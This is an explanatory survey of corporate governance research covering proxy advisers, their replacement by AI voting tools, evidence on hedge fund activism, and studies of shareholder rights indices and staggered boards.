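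Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner (2026), in *When Do Proxy Advisors Improve Corporate Decisions*, assume that the board knows at least as much as any single shareholder. On that assumption alone, shareholders do best to approve every board proposal without doing any research. But the paper also considers shareholders who can see a proxy adviser's recommendation before deciding whether to do research. The adviser's objections can then direct them to the few proposals worth researching, even if the adviser is not especially accurate. Wagner chaired a non-profit proxy adviser until 2019.

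### Conflicts and errors

ISS sells recommendations to investors and consulting to the companies it judges, so a company might buy consulting in the hope of a better recommendation. ISS says a firewall separates the two businesses. Glass Lewis now sells consulting too, and neither firm reveals which companies are its clients, so it is hard to test whether clients get better recommendations.

Tao Li found in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (2018) that ISS became more critical of a company's management after Glass Lewis, which did no consulting at the time, began to cover the same company. This is indirect evidence that ISS had been too lenient while it had no competitor.

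In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) used an AI model as a benchmark for the proxy adviser ISS. They gave the model shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, both sides' arguments and ISS's published guidelines, and asked it how ISS ought to vote. The model agreed with ISS 75% of the time. ISS was more likely to oppose a proposal that the model supported when the company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant. Lee and Souther treat this result cautiously because companies rarely name the consultant, and those that hire one may also lobby harder in other ways.

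The benchmark is rough. If ISS backed about 70% of the proposals in this sample, as it did in 2016 and 2017, a program that always voted in favour would have matched ISS almost as often. ISS's guidelines have also become harder to check against its recommendations. In 2021, nearly 45% of its guidelines on shareholder proposals called for a case-by-case decision, up from less than 15% in the early years of the sample.

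Companies also complain of mistakes. From 2016 to 2018 they made 107 filings disputing recommendations, in which the ACCF counted 39 alleged factual errors, 51 analytical errors and 49 other disputes. Russell 3000 companies held perhaps 9,000 annual meetings over those years, so there was about one filing per 80 meetings. The true error rate could be higher, since companies have no reason to dispute mistakes in their favour, or lower, since investors' representatives say most of the alleged errors are disagreements about method.

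Some shareholder votes have no single right answer. In 2024, the medical device maker AtriCure asked shareholders to exempt its officers from some damages, which Delaware law had recently begun to allow. ISS supported the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it. Lux and colleagues object more to Glass Lewis giving the same recommendation to clients who probably disagreed with one another than to either adviser's answer. ISS ran about 480 customised policies in 2025, and Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a single standard recommendation in 2027. But clients who have never thought about their own views may still end up with whichever option Glass Lewis presents first.

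Defenders quoted in *Proxy Advisory Firms* reply that institutions are sophisticated customers who can ignore the advice or stop buying it. But rational apathy gives institutions little reason to pay for better advice.

### The campaign against the advisers

In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and criticised their support for diversity policies and for environmental and social causes. In the same order, he told antitrust agencies to investigate the advisers, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Withdraws 1987 Business Review Letter Issued to ISS* (2026).

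On 5 August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it had no current intention of challenging ISS under antitrust law. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the department had assumed ISS would advise only on voting and governance, not on companies' operations. In withdrawing the letter, the department did not accuse ISS of breaking the law, and it said that following an adviser's recommendation does not in itself raise a competition concern.

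The SEC is also investigating whether ISS puts political aims ahead of its clients' interests. In September it asked a federal court to make ISS hand over four years of records that identify clients and show how they voted (Mijares Torres, *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe*, 2026). ISS calls the demand unconstitutional (ISS STOXX, *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information*, 2026) and says it would expose clients to retaliation for how they vote. At a hearing in late October, the judge seemed reluctant to block the subpoena, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*.

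The SEC can hardly test for biased advice without seeing what ISS told each client. Mutual funds already publish their votes, so they have less to lose from disclosure. But other clients have kept their votes private, and some might vote against management less often if they expected officials to see those votes.

At least thirteen states have proposed or passed their own restrictions on proxy advisers, and Florida has brought an antitrust suit, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* (2026). Some of the state laws burden only advice to vote against management. A federal judge blocked one such law in Kansas after both advisers sued, according to Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*. A rule that burdens only criticism will mostly make advisers criticise less, without making their advice more accurate, and their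 clients will then approve more of what boards propose.

### Replacing advisers with AI

Some investors have stopped using advisers. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, said it would drop them for its American votes. An AI system called Proxy IQ now analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, according to Private Banker International. Wells Fargo's wealth management business announced a similar change the same month. *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) recounts that Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had called the advisers incompetent. Dimon has a personal stake in the matter, because the advisers had recommended votes against his pay and against his serving as both chairman and chief executive.

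AI could make research cheaper and so restore the independent research that advisers displaced. If research cost 0.5% of the stake instead of 1.5% in the example with 35 shareholders and no adviser, about 94% of shareholders would do it, and the majority would be right about 96% of the time. But this holds only if their mistakes are independent. If they all used AI tools that gave the same answer, with the same 65% accuracy, the majority would be right only 65% of the time, less often than with the adviser.

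Real tools will fall somewhere in between. Managers can give them different instructions, but many will probably run on models from the same few AI companies, and nearly all will read the same proxy statement, written by the company holding the vote. Like an AI system on a board, such a tool will have trouble detecting what that company left out. Still, some evidence suggests that AI can find things advisers miss. In Lee and Souther's study, companies had more environmental and social incidents in the year after the AI model supported a proposal on those subjects, while ISS's recommendations did not predict such incidents.

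Moving voting decisions in-house also brings back a conflict of interest that outsourcing was meant to avoid. JPMorgan's bankers sell services to many of the companies whose shares its asset managers vote, and those companies' executives don't want it to vote against them. Using an outside adviser lets a manager deflect some of the blame for an unwelcome vote. Large managers that do their own analysis already side with boards more often than ISS does, so votes will probably shift towards management if others follow JPMorgan, which could reflect better judgment or more deference.

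The portfolio managers who receive Proxy IQ's recommendations can reject them, as ISS's clients always could. Whether they do so will depend on how much time they have, and 3,000 meetings produce tens of thousands of items. Glass Lewis' *AI and the Fiduciary Test* argues that building experts' judgment into the system is very different from having people review its output afterwards. Glass Lewis has a business interest in that distinction, but its concern about late review is reasonable. Hu and colleagues expect competition to reduce human involvement, because supervising an AI system costs much more than running it.

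They propose that advisers flag items involving difficult trade-offs or high stakes by default for every client, and that regulators ban votes cast without any human judgment. Flags would cost little and reach inattentive investors who never ask for them. The ban would be harder to enforce, because a manager can approve a flagged recommendation in seconds without reading it. A ban also seems unlikely for now. SEC chairman Paul Atkins wants managers to rely less on any single source of advice, according to EconoTimes, but the SEC's December guidance lets them agree with clients not to vote at all.

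## Do activist investors change how companies are run?

Most shareholders vote on other people's proposals, but an activist investor buys shares to press for its own changes. The activist is usually a hedge fund, a private fund open only to institutions and wealthy people. Its manager typically charges 2% of the assets a year and keeps 20% of the profits. A manager whose fund has $60 million invested in a company therefore earns about $120,000 when the company's shares rise by 1%. That is 30 times what the index manager in the earlier example would earn in a year from the same rise on a far larger stake.

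Activists seldom own enough shares to control a company, so they have to persuade either its executives or its other shareholders. Brav, Jiang and Li (2022), in *Governance by Persuasion*, define hedge fund activism as pressure on management from an investor with a minority stake.

### How a campaign works

An activist fund typically looks for a profitable company that pays out little to shareholders and whose shares are cheap compared with its assets. The fund buys shares quietly at first. Once it owns more than 5% and wants to influence management, it must disclose its stake and plans in a filing called Schedule 13D. Since 2024 it has had five business days to file, and it can keep buying in the meantime. At very large companies 5% would cost too much, so activists often start with less.

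Private talks usually come next, and then public criticism if the talks fail. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) describes a campaign by the hedge fund Pirate Capital, which disclosed a 7.9% stake in James River Coal in November 2005. The following February, Pirate wrote to the board, blaming the low share price partly on the chief executive's inexperience in coal, and demanded that the company consider a sale. A month later, the company hired a bank to look for bidders. Pirate then asked for board seats. In August the company gave it three, and Pirate dropped its proposals for the annual meeting.

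If the two sides cannot agree, the activist can nominate its own candidates for the board, normally for a minority of the seats. Since 2022, both sides have had to list all the candidates on their proxy cards, so a shareholder can vote for some nominees from each side. Many contests still end in a settlement before the vote. The company appoints one or more directors the activist likes, and the activist promises not to campaign against it for a while.

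### Prices, success rates and dismissals

Brav and colleagues collected 1,059 campaigns by 236 hedge funds between 2001 and 2006. From 20 trading days before a campaign was disclosed to 20 days after, the target's shares beat the market by an average of about 7%, and the gain did not reverse over the following year. But 38% of targets did no better than the market in those weeks.

The study's often-quoted finding that activists fully or partly succeeded two-thirds of the time covers only the 548 campaigns with a specific public goal. Of these, 41% succeeded and 26% partly succeeded. In the campaigns without such a goal, the fund said only that it wanted to talk to management about raising the share price, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it got anything. Known full or partial successes therefore make up about a third of all the campaigns.

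In the year after an activist campaign began, chief executives left at a rate 12 percentage points higher than at similar companies. The gap had been 2.5 points in the year before the campaign. Their pay also fell by about $1 million relative to their peers.

Many of the funds were not experts in their targets' businesses. They mostly raised issues that can come up at any company, such as idle cash, weak governance or too many unrelated divisions. But share prices rose most when funds demanded that the company sell itself (8.5%) or change its strategy (6%), and hardly moved when the demands were about governance or payouts. An outsider can push for a sale without knowing how to run the business, because bidders will do their own research and decide what to offer.

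A proxy fight is a poor investment unless the activist expects a large gain. Nickolay Gantchev's *The Costs of Shareholder Activism* (2013) estimated that a campaign ending in a proxy fight cost the activist an average of $10.7 million. In Brav and colleagues' data, the median stake a fund first disclosed was $11.9 million, and a 7% gain on that is about $830,000.

### The next five years

Critics of activism, led by the corporate lawyer Martin Lipton, argued that the early gains came at the expense of later performance. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) tested this by following the targets of about 2,000 campaigns, launched from 1994 to 2007, for five years each. Its main measure was Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the book value of both. The average target's Q was 0.47 below its industry's average in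 the year of the campaign and 0.14 below five years later. Return on assets also recovered, from 2.5 percentage points below the industry average to 0.4 below.

Bebchuk and colleagues found no later fall in share prices that would cancel the initial rise, and no slump in the three years after the activist sold its stake. This was also true of hostile campaigns and of those that pushed companies to borrow more, invest less or pay out more cash. By the fifth year, about half the targets had left the data, mostly because another company had bought them.

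deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-term economic consequences of hedge fund activist interventions*, looked at which companies the gains came from. Over two years, the average target beat similar companies by 5.9%. But the smallest fifth of targets, worth an average of just $22 million each, gained 36%, while the other four-fifths lost 1.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A saver with a diversified portfolio has very little money in $22 million companies. When deHaan and colleagues weighted each target by its size, the two-year return was also indistinguishable from zero.

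The other large gains were at companies that were later taken over. These companies made up 19% of targets and had a size-weighted return of 26%. Targets that stayed public for at least two years showed no significant gain. A takeover changes how a company is run, but part of the gain to the target's shareholders may be a loss to the buyer's shareholders if the buyer paid too much.

deHaan and colleagues also questioned the recovery in operating performance. Suppose two companies both earn 6% on their assets, but one has fallen from 10% and the other has risen from 2%. The first may well recover without any help. Activists tend to choose companies like the first, while earlier studies had often compared them with companies like the second. When deHaan and colleagues matched targets with companies that had been on a similar trend, the improvement disappeared. They did not use Tobin's Q, because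 it includes the share price and so can rise merely because investors expect a takeover.

They found no evidence of harm either, so their results do not support Lipton. For a typical large target that stays independent, the best estimate is that an activist makes little difference to shareholders' long-run wealth. Published studies may also overstate the short-run effect. Bajzik, Havranek and colleagues, in *Does Shareholder Activism Create Value?*, combined 1,973 estimates from 67 studies of all kinds of shareholder activism. After they corrected for journals' preference for striking results, the average price effect was between 0% and 1.5%.

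### Good picking or good steering?

Even a lasting rise in value does not prove that the activist caused it. A fund that is good at spotting undervalued shares would see them rise even if it never spoke to management. Disclosing its stake might also push the price up, because other investors would learn that a skilled buyer thinks the shares are cheap.

Brav and colleagues tried to separate the two in several ways:

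- **Hostile campaigns.** Prices rose 3.9 percentage points more when the activist began with hostile tactics. Managers were resisting these changes, so they would probably not have made them unprompted.
- **Stakes already public.** In 312 campaigns, investors could already see that the fund owned a sizeable stake. The price still rose by about 4% when it announced that it wanted to influence management.
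- **Failed campaigns.** When a fund gave up and sold, the shares fell by about 4%. If it had only been picking stocks, its failure to change the company should not have mattered.

None of these tests is conclusive. Funds probably start expensive fights only where they expect the largest gains, whatever the cause of those gains, and a fund that gives up may have learned something bad about the company. Bebchuk and colleagues also found that performance improved when a large shareholder switched from passive to active, but not when a passive investor bought a large stake. That is better evidence, though an investor might switch just when a recovery looks likely.

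Albuquerque, Fos and Schroth (2020), in *Value Creation in Shareholder Activism*, modelled an investor's choice between activism and staying passive. Activism is costly, so an investor should choose it only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. They used investors' choices and the price reactions to them to estimate what would have happened if the same investor had bought the same stake and stayed passive. They attributed 74.8% of the average price rise to the intervention, 13.4% to stock picking and 11.8% to the way investors select themselves into activism. The average rise was 6.34%, according to the business school EDHEC, so the intervention accounts for about 4.7 percentage points.

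These figures reflect what investors expected on the day. If deHaan and colleagues are right, those expectations were too optimistic for most sizable companies. Activists clearly get companies sold and chief executives replaced, but the evidence that they make large companies better at their business is much weaker.

Bebchuk and colleagues reply that whether activists improve companies or merely pick good stocks hardly matters for policy, because nobody needs protection from good stock pickers. This is a fair answer to people who want to restrict activism, but it does not help establish whether shareholders can change how companies are run.

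### Creditors, workers and research

Shareholders could also gain at other people's expense. If a company borrows more to pay a dividend, its existing lenders bear more risk for the same interest. Brav and colleagues found little sign of this. Share prices rose by 9.5% at targets with no long-term debt and by 7.2% at the others, but if the gains came at lenders' expense, the targets with debt should have risen more. However, in *The Impact of Hedge Fund Activism on the Target Firm's Existing Bondholders* (2011), April Klein and Emanuel Zur examined bond prices and found that bondholders lost an average of 3.9% around the disclosure. Their test is more direct, although it covers only companies with traded bonds.

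Workers seem to gain little from activist campaigns. In *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), Brav, Jiang and Hyunseob Kim used census data on factories and found that output per hour rose after a campaign, but wages did not rise with it.

There is less evidence that activists cut companies' investment. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent change in spending on research, advertising or equipment. In *How Does Hedge Fund Activism Reshape Corporate Innovation?* (2018), Brav and three co-authors did find that targeted companies spent less on research, but those companies went on to produce more patents, and more heavily cited ones.

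### Asking the question for someone else

In *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (2013), Gilson and Gordon explained how a fund with 6% of the votes, or far less, can get its way. Most institutions, such as index managers, have little reason to start a campaign, because their rivals would share the gain. But they have reason to vote sensibly once someone else has done the research and given them a clear choice. Gilson and Gordon called these institutions reticent rather than apathetic.

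Activists specialise in finding a company's problems and presenting shareholders with a choice. Institutional investors then decide, because they hold enough of the votes. *The Rise of Agency Capitalism and the Role of Shareholder Activists* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019) reports that institutions are said to own over 70% of the 1,000 largest American companies. An activist with a foolish or self-serving plan should therefore fail to win their support.

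In Fama and Jensen's terms, the activist initiates proposals in place of the executives, and the institutions decide whether to ratify them. The institutions' job is easier than that of the Israeli boards, which nearly always saw only one option, because the institutions hear from two sides, each with a reason to point out what the other left out.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The oil company ExxonMobil lost $22 billion in 2020. That December, a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 began a campaign against it with about 0.02% of the shares, worth roughly $40 million. The fund complained that Exxon had wasted money on poor projects and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. It also pointed out that none of the independent directors had worked elsewhere in the energy industry, and nominated four people who had.

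In May 2021, shareholders elected three of the candidates to Exxon's 12-member board. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each voted for at least two, and both main proxy advisers recommended some of them. This is close to what Gilson and Gordon described. The institutions could see that Exxon's returns had been poor and that the candidates had relevant experience, and they did not have to know which oilfields the company should develop.

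Exxon's share price then rose by about 168% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, but most of this was a recovery that the whole industry shared, helped by high oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Shares in its rival Chevron, which had no such contest, rose by about 113% over the same period. Exxon's shares had fallen further in the pandemic, and measured from the end of 2019, they rose by 58% and Chevron's by 49%. Exxon had also announced large cuts to its investment plans a week before Engine No. 1 made its campaign public.

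The new directors' influence on Exxon's climate strategy is hard to see. In 2022 Exxon set a goal of net zero emissions by 2050, but only for its own operations, not for the fuel its customers burn. In 2024 it completed its purchase of the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. It raised its planned spending on lower-emission projects for 2025–2030 to as much as $30 billion, then cut that to $20 billion in December 2025. The directors may have persuaded their colleagues to be more careful with money, or come to agree with the existing strategy once they saw Exxon's internal figures.

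### Trian at Disney

Nelson Peltz's hedge fund, Trian, asked for a seat on Disney's board in January 2023. In February, Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, announced $5.5 billion of savings and 7,000 job cuts, and Peltz dropped his bid the next day. He returned that autumn, controlling about $3 billion of shares, less than 2% of the company, and nominated himself and a former Disney finance chief for the board. He wanted higher streaming profits and a proper plan for replacing Iger.

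All of Disney's candidates won in April 2024, and Peltz got about 31% of the vote. ISS supported him, but Glass Lewis, Vanguard and BlackRock did not. Disney's shares had risen by about half in the previous six months, so its directors could argue that their own plan was working. Peltz also had little experience in media, whereas Engine No. 1's candidates knew the energy business.

Before the vote, Disney had raised its savings target, restored its dividend and added two directors. It may have been responding to Trian, to its own poor results or to both. Trian sold its shares soon after the vote at about $120 each and reportedly made around $1 billion. The shares ended the year at about $111. One of the new directors, James Gorman, led the search for Iger's successor, and in February 2026 Disney chose Josh D'Amaro, who ran its theme parks.

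Trian may therefore have changed Disney more by threatening a proxy contest than Engine No. 1 changed Exxon by winning one. The two cases can't prove this, because nobody knows what either company would have done without an activist investor.

### Settlements in 2025 and 2026

The bank Barclays counted a record 255 activist campaigns worldwide in 2025, six more than the previous high in 2018 (Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues, *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism*, 2026). More than half were in the United States. Barclays (2026) counted 136 in the first half of 2026, up from 130 a year earlier. The share of new campaigns with merger-related demands fell from 61% in the last quarter of 2025 to 29% in the first quarter of 2026 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Shareholder Activism*, 2026).

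Few of these disputes reach a vote. London South East (2025) reported that activists won 98 board seats in the first nine months of 2025, 17% more than a year earlier, as American settlements rose by nearly half. In the first half of 2026, settlements were the only real way for activists to get board seats, according to Giblin's *Wildest Campaigns of 2026* (2026). The Forum's *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (2026) reports that seats had also become harder to win.

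Private settlements between activists and executives are a problem for Gilson and Gordon's theory. The law professor John Coffee objected in *The Agency Costs of Activism* that the institutions never get to decide in these cases. An investor with a few percent of the shares can then impose its plans on others who own far more. The chief executive may give the activist a board seat to save their own job, even if most shareholders would have sided with management.

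Institutions still have some influence over a settlement, because each side's bargaining position depends on how it expects them to vote. Executives who are confident that the largest index managers will support the sitting directors, as those managers have recently tended to do, can refuse to settle or offer less. The SEC's December guidance could change these calculations again. If index managers vote only on mergers and contested elections, they will still vote on the disputes that activists bring to them. If they stop voting altogether, activists will have to win over the remaining shareholders, many of whom do not vote.

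## Do stronger shareholder rights raise firm value?

Activists have more leverage at companies where every director faces election each year, because a challenger can replace the whole board at one meeting. If directors serve staggered terms, the challenger has to win two elections, held a year apart. If shareholders' authority improves how executives run companies, companies whose rules give shareholders more power should be worth more.

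### Scoring a company's rules

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003) tested whether stronger shareholder rights raise firm value in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* by counting how many of 24 rules affecting shareholders' power applied at each of about 1,500 large American companies. Many companies had adopted such rules in the 1980s to fend off hostile takeovers, in which a buyer bids for a company against its board's wishes.

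A company gets one point for each rule that weakens shareholders, however strict the rule is and whether or not it does any harm. Two of the 24 rules help shareholders, so a company gets a point for each of those it lacks. If a state law duplicates a company's own rule, the two count as one. The table scores an invented company, and the last column uses a later, narrower index.

| Feature of the company | Governance index (24 rules) | Entrenchment index (6 rules) |
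|---|---|---|
| Staggered board | 1 | 1 |
| Poison pill: if anyone buys more than a set stake, the other shareholders can buy new shares cheaply | 1 | 1 |
| Golden parachutes: large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover | 1 | 1 |
| Limits on shareholders' power to call special meetings | 1 | 0 |
| Blank-cheque shares: the board can create a new class of shares on terms it chooses | 1 | 0 |
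| Limits on directors' liability | 1 | 0 |
| No cumulative voting, which would let a minority pool its votes on one candidate | 1 | 0 |
| No secret ballot | 1 | 0 |
| State law that delays mergers with a hostile buyer | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum price for takeovers, in both the charter and state law | 1 | 0 |
| None of the other 14 restrictions | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **3** |

The average score was about nine. Gompers and colleagues called companies scoring five or less "democracies" and those scoring 14 or more "dictatorships". A dollar invested in the democracies in September 1990 grew to $7.07 by the end of 1999, while a dollar in the dictatorships grew to $3.39. The researchers adjusted for four known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. An investor who bought the democracies and shorted the dictatorships (sold borrowed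 shares to buy back later) would still have earned 0.71% a month, or about 8.5% a year.

Companies with more restrictions also had a lower Tobin's Q, the ratio of market value to book value. Each extra point was associated with a Q about 0.02 lower in 1990 and 0.11 lower in 1999.

Gompers and colleagues did not claim to have shown that the rules caused these differences. Protected managers may have wasted money in ways investors had not expected, and companies with more restrictions did invest more and make more acquisitions. Managers might instead have adopted the rules because they foresaw bad times, but the researchers found no sign of this. The rules may also have been more common at companies that did badly for other reasons, and other company characteristics could explain up to a third of the gap.

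### Six rules instead of 24

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009) argued in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* that most of the 24 rules make little difference. Their entrenchment index counts only staggered boards, poison pills, golden parachutes, limits on shareholders' power to change the bylaws, and requirements for more than a simple majority to approve mergers or charter changes.

They chose these six because shareholders had voted against them. In 2003 and 2004, proposals against staggered boards passed 91% of the time, those against poison pills 72%, those against golden parachutes 62%, and those against supermajority rules every time. Shareholders had made few or no proposals on 17 of the other 18 rules, and their proposals for cumulative voting, the remaining rule, passed only 7% of the time. Six leading takeover lawyers also thought the chosen rules could matter.

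Tobin's Q fell with each extra rule on the short list of six, while the other 18 rules together showed no negative link with value. From 1990 to 2003, buying companies with none of the six rules and shorting those with five or six would have earned about 7% a year. The index became a standard tool. Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the Entrenchment Index* (2015) lists the studies that had used it by May of that year.

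Many of the discarded rules do little in practice. A state law that delays hostile mergers gives little extra protection to a board with a poison pill, which is a stronger defence. Lawyers often make pills out of blank-cheque shares, but about 45% of companies without such shares still had a pill in 2002. Limits on liability protect directors from damages they almost never have to pay.

The poison pill, one of the remaining six, has a similar weakness. A board can adopt one after a hostile bid arrives, without asking shareholders, so a company without a pill is nearly as well defended as one with it. Having a pill may mostly show that the board is worried. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell knew of this objection but kept the pill in their index because lawyers still advised nervous clients to adopt one early.

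The choice of rules also benefited from hindsight. By 2003, investors had seen which companies did badly in the 1990s, and newspapers had been reporting the findings of Gompers and colleagues since 2001. Both could have influenced which rules shareholders opposed, which makes the link between those rules and past returns weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why value and returns are different tests

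Bad governance can lower a company's value permanently without lowering the return on its shares. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, and two companies each have $100 million of assets and pay out all their profits. One earns $10 million a year. The other earns $8 million because its managers waste money and nobody can remove them. Investors who understand this will value the first company at $100 million and the second at $80 million. Tobin's Q is 1.0 for the first and 0.8 for the second, but shareholders who buy at these prices earn 10% a year from either company.

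If investors mistake the second company for the first, they will pay $100 million for it, earn only 8% a year, and lose $20 million when they discover the mistake. Anyone who buys after that earns 10%. So weak rights could have caused the poor returns of the 1990s only by surprising investors.

Core, Guay and Rusticus (2006) looked for that surprise in *Does Weak Governance Cause Weak Stock Returns?* They confirmed that companies with weak shareholder rights earned lower operating profits on their assets, but stock analysts had forecast this. In the three days around earnings announcements, the democracies' shares beat the dictatorships' by only 0.21 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Buyers acquired 4.1% of the dictatorships a year and 4.5% of the democracies, so a lack of takeovers is unlikely to have surprised investors either.

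Core and colleagues suspected that the technology boom had produced some of the gap. In raw returns, nearly all of it arose between 1997 and 1999, and from 2000 to 2003 the dictatorships returned about 10% a year more than the democracies. Computers had been the largest industry among the democracies in 1990. Gompers and colleagues had already found that the gap fell from 0.71% to 0.47% a month when they compared each company with others in the same broad industry. In *A Reexamination of Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, Johnson, Moorman and Sorescu (2009) used tests designed for groups of companies that cluster in different industries and found no statistically significant abnormal returns.

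Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, defended the idea that investors had been surprised. They found that the strategy earned no significant return from 2000 to 2008, while the link between weak rights and low value persisted. This is what we would expect from the example with two companies once investors have learned the truth. Newspapers, institutional investors and academics also became much more interested in governance around 2001 and 2002. Before then, good earnings at companies with strong rights surprised the market and analysts more than good earnings elsewhere did, but afterwards this difference disappeared.

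That last finding conflicts with Core and colleagues' results for mostly the same years, so the answer seems to depend on how researchers measure surprise. The timing is also inconclusive, because attention to governance rose just after the technology bubble burst, though Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang report that their results hold without technology companies and after adjusting for industry. If the gap in returns was real, learning explains well why it vanished. Whether or not it was real, past returns no longer give much support to stronger shareholder rights, so the argument for them has to rest on firm value.

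### Errors in the scores

Nearly all this research relied on the same published summaries of companies' rules. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) checked those summaries against the charters of 2,715 companies. They collected the charters by hand and had lawyers and law students record what each one contained. They put the error rate of the 24-rule index above 80%.

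An index with 24 parts can reach such a figure even if each part is fairly accurate. If each part were independently wrong 7% of the time, about 82% of companies would have at least one mistake in their score. But the summaries were wrong about special meetings 64% of the time and about staggered boards 17% of the time. Some of these may not be real errors, because companies can also put such rules in their bylaws, and the project collected charters.

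With corrected scores, the gap in returns between democracies and dictatorships fell from 0.71% a month to between 0.50% and 0.59%. Random mistakes usually make a real relationship look weaker, because they mix the two kinds of company together, so correcting them should have widened the gap. Since the gap narrowed, part of the original result may have come from the mistakes. The studies of firm value used the same summaries, so their results also need to be checked with corrected scores.

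### Do weak rights lower value, or does low value lead to weak rights?

Managers of companies with cheap shares have the most reason to fear a takeover, and therefore to adopt defences. In 2002, only one of the 15 companies worth more than $100 billion had more than three of the six entrenching rules, probably because nobody could afford to buy companies that large, so they hardly needed defences.

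Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell tried to rule this out. Companies with high entrenchment scores in 1990 had lower values a decade later, even after allowing for their 1990 values. A company's value also tended to fall when it added entrenching rules. These tests only reduce the problem, because a board that expects trouble might add a golden parachute before the share price falls. Companies also rarely changed their staggered boards in those years, so comparing a company's value over time reveals little about the effect of that rule.

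Martijn Cremers and Allen Ferrell found better evidence in *Thirty Years of Shareholder Rights and Firm Value* (2014), which traced companies' rules back to 1978. Restrictions on shareholders were associated with low firm value only after 1985, when Delaware's Supreme Court approved the poison pill and so made other takeover defences more powerful. Struggling companies did not choose the date of that ruling, so the change is harder to attribute to their adopting more restrictions. But the takeover boom of the 1980s could also have changed how the rules affected firm value.

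The effect of shareholder rights on firm value may also depend on competition. *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices* (Giroud and Mueller, 2011) linked weak rights to lower value, lower productivity and worse acquisitions, but only in industries with little competition. In other industries, competition may discipline wasteful managers before shareholders need to. Activist hedge funds were also more likely to target weakly governed companies in less competitive industries, where shareholders had the most to gain.

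CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) presents a more basic challenge to the entrenchment index. The research it describes, by Cremers, Saura Masconale and Simone Sepe, divided the index's six rules by whether shareholders must approve them. Rules that need approval, such as staggered boards, were associated with higher firm value, while poison pills and golden parachutes, which a board can adopt alone, were associated with lower value. Shareholders may therefore sometimes be wise to limit their own power. But boards can adopt pills and parachutes quickly when a company gets into trouble, which would make them look harmful even if they had no effect.

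### Staggered boards

The most studied of these rules is the staggered board, which is a strong takeover defence when combined with a poison pill. The pill makes it ruinously expensive for a hostile bidder to buy more than a set stake, usually 10% or 15%, unless the board cancels the pill. The bidder must therefore win control of the board first, which a staggered board delays. Supporters say this defence lets managers invest for the long term and bargain for a better price. Opponents say it mainly protects bad managers.

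Early studies mostly supported opponents of staggered boards. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen linked these boards to lower firm value in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005). Olubunmi Faleye found in 2007 that share prices fell when companies announced they would adopt one, and Re-Jin Guo, Timothy Kruse and Tom Nohel found in 2008 that prices rose when companies announced they would drop one. But Thomas Bates, David Becher and Michael Lemmon found in *Board Classification and Managerial Entrenchment* (2008) that staggered boards made takeover bids only somewhat less likely, and that the bids that were made succeeded just as often. They thought the cost to shareholders was small.

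A takeover battle then provided a natural experiment. In 2010, Air Products was trying to buy its rival Airgas, which had both a staggered board and a poison pill. Airgas's shareholders elected three Air Products nominees to the board and voted to hold the next annual meeting only four months later, which would have given Air Products an early chance to win a majority of the board. A Delaware court upheld the change in October, weakening staggered boards in general, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in November. Alma Cohen and Charles Wang found in *How Do Staggered Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (2013) that shares in the companies most exposed to the rulings rose after the first and fell after the second. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov replied that the effect was no longer significant without very small companies, while Cohen and Wang maintained that it held in most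 such checks.

These tests measure what investors expected, and investors can be wrong. Once the three new directors at Airgas had joined the board and seen the company's plans, they agreed with their colleagues that Air Products' final offer of $70 a share was too low. Airgas stayed independent, and in 2015 it agreed to sell itself to another company for $143 a share. The S&P 500 had risen by only about half by then. One case cannot settle the argument, but here the defence let directors with inside information block an offer that many shareholders would have accepted.

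Later studies followed companies for longer. In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Sepe found no sign that adopting a staggered board lowered value between 1978 and 2015, and some gains at innovative companies. Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon found no significant effect on firm value, on average, in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2018).

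The most convincing evidence in favour of staggered boards comes from Massachusetts, which in 1990 imposed them on companies incorporated there, after a British conglomerate tried to take over a local manufacturer. The companies did not choose the change, so reverse causation is much less of a problem. Wang, whose earlier work on the Airgas rulings had found that staggered boards did harm, reported with Robert Daines and Shelley Li in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (2021) that the affected companies' value rose, along with their investment, research spending and patents. The gains came mainly at innovative companies. Massachusetts had many technology companies at the start of a technology boom, so the result depends on how well the researchers matched them with similar companies elsewhere.

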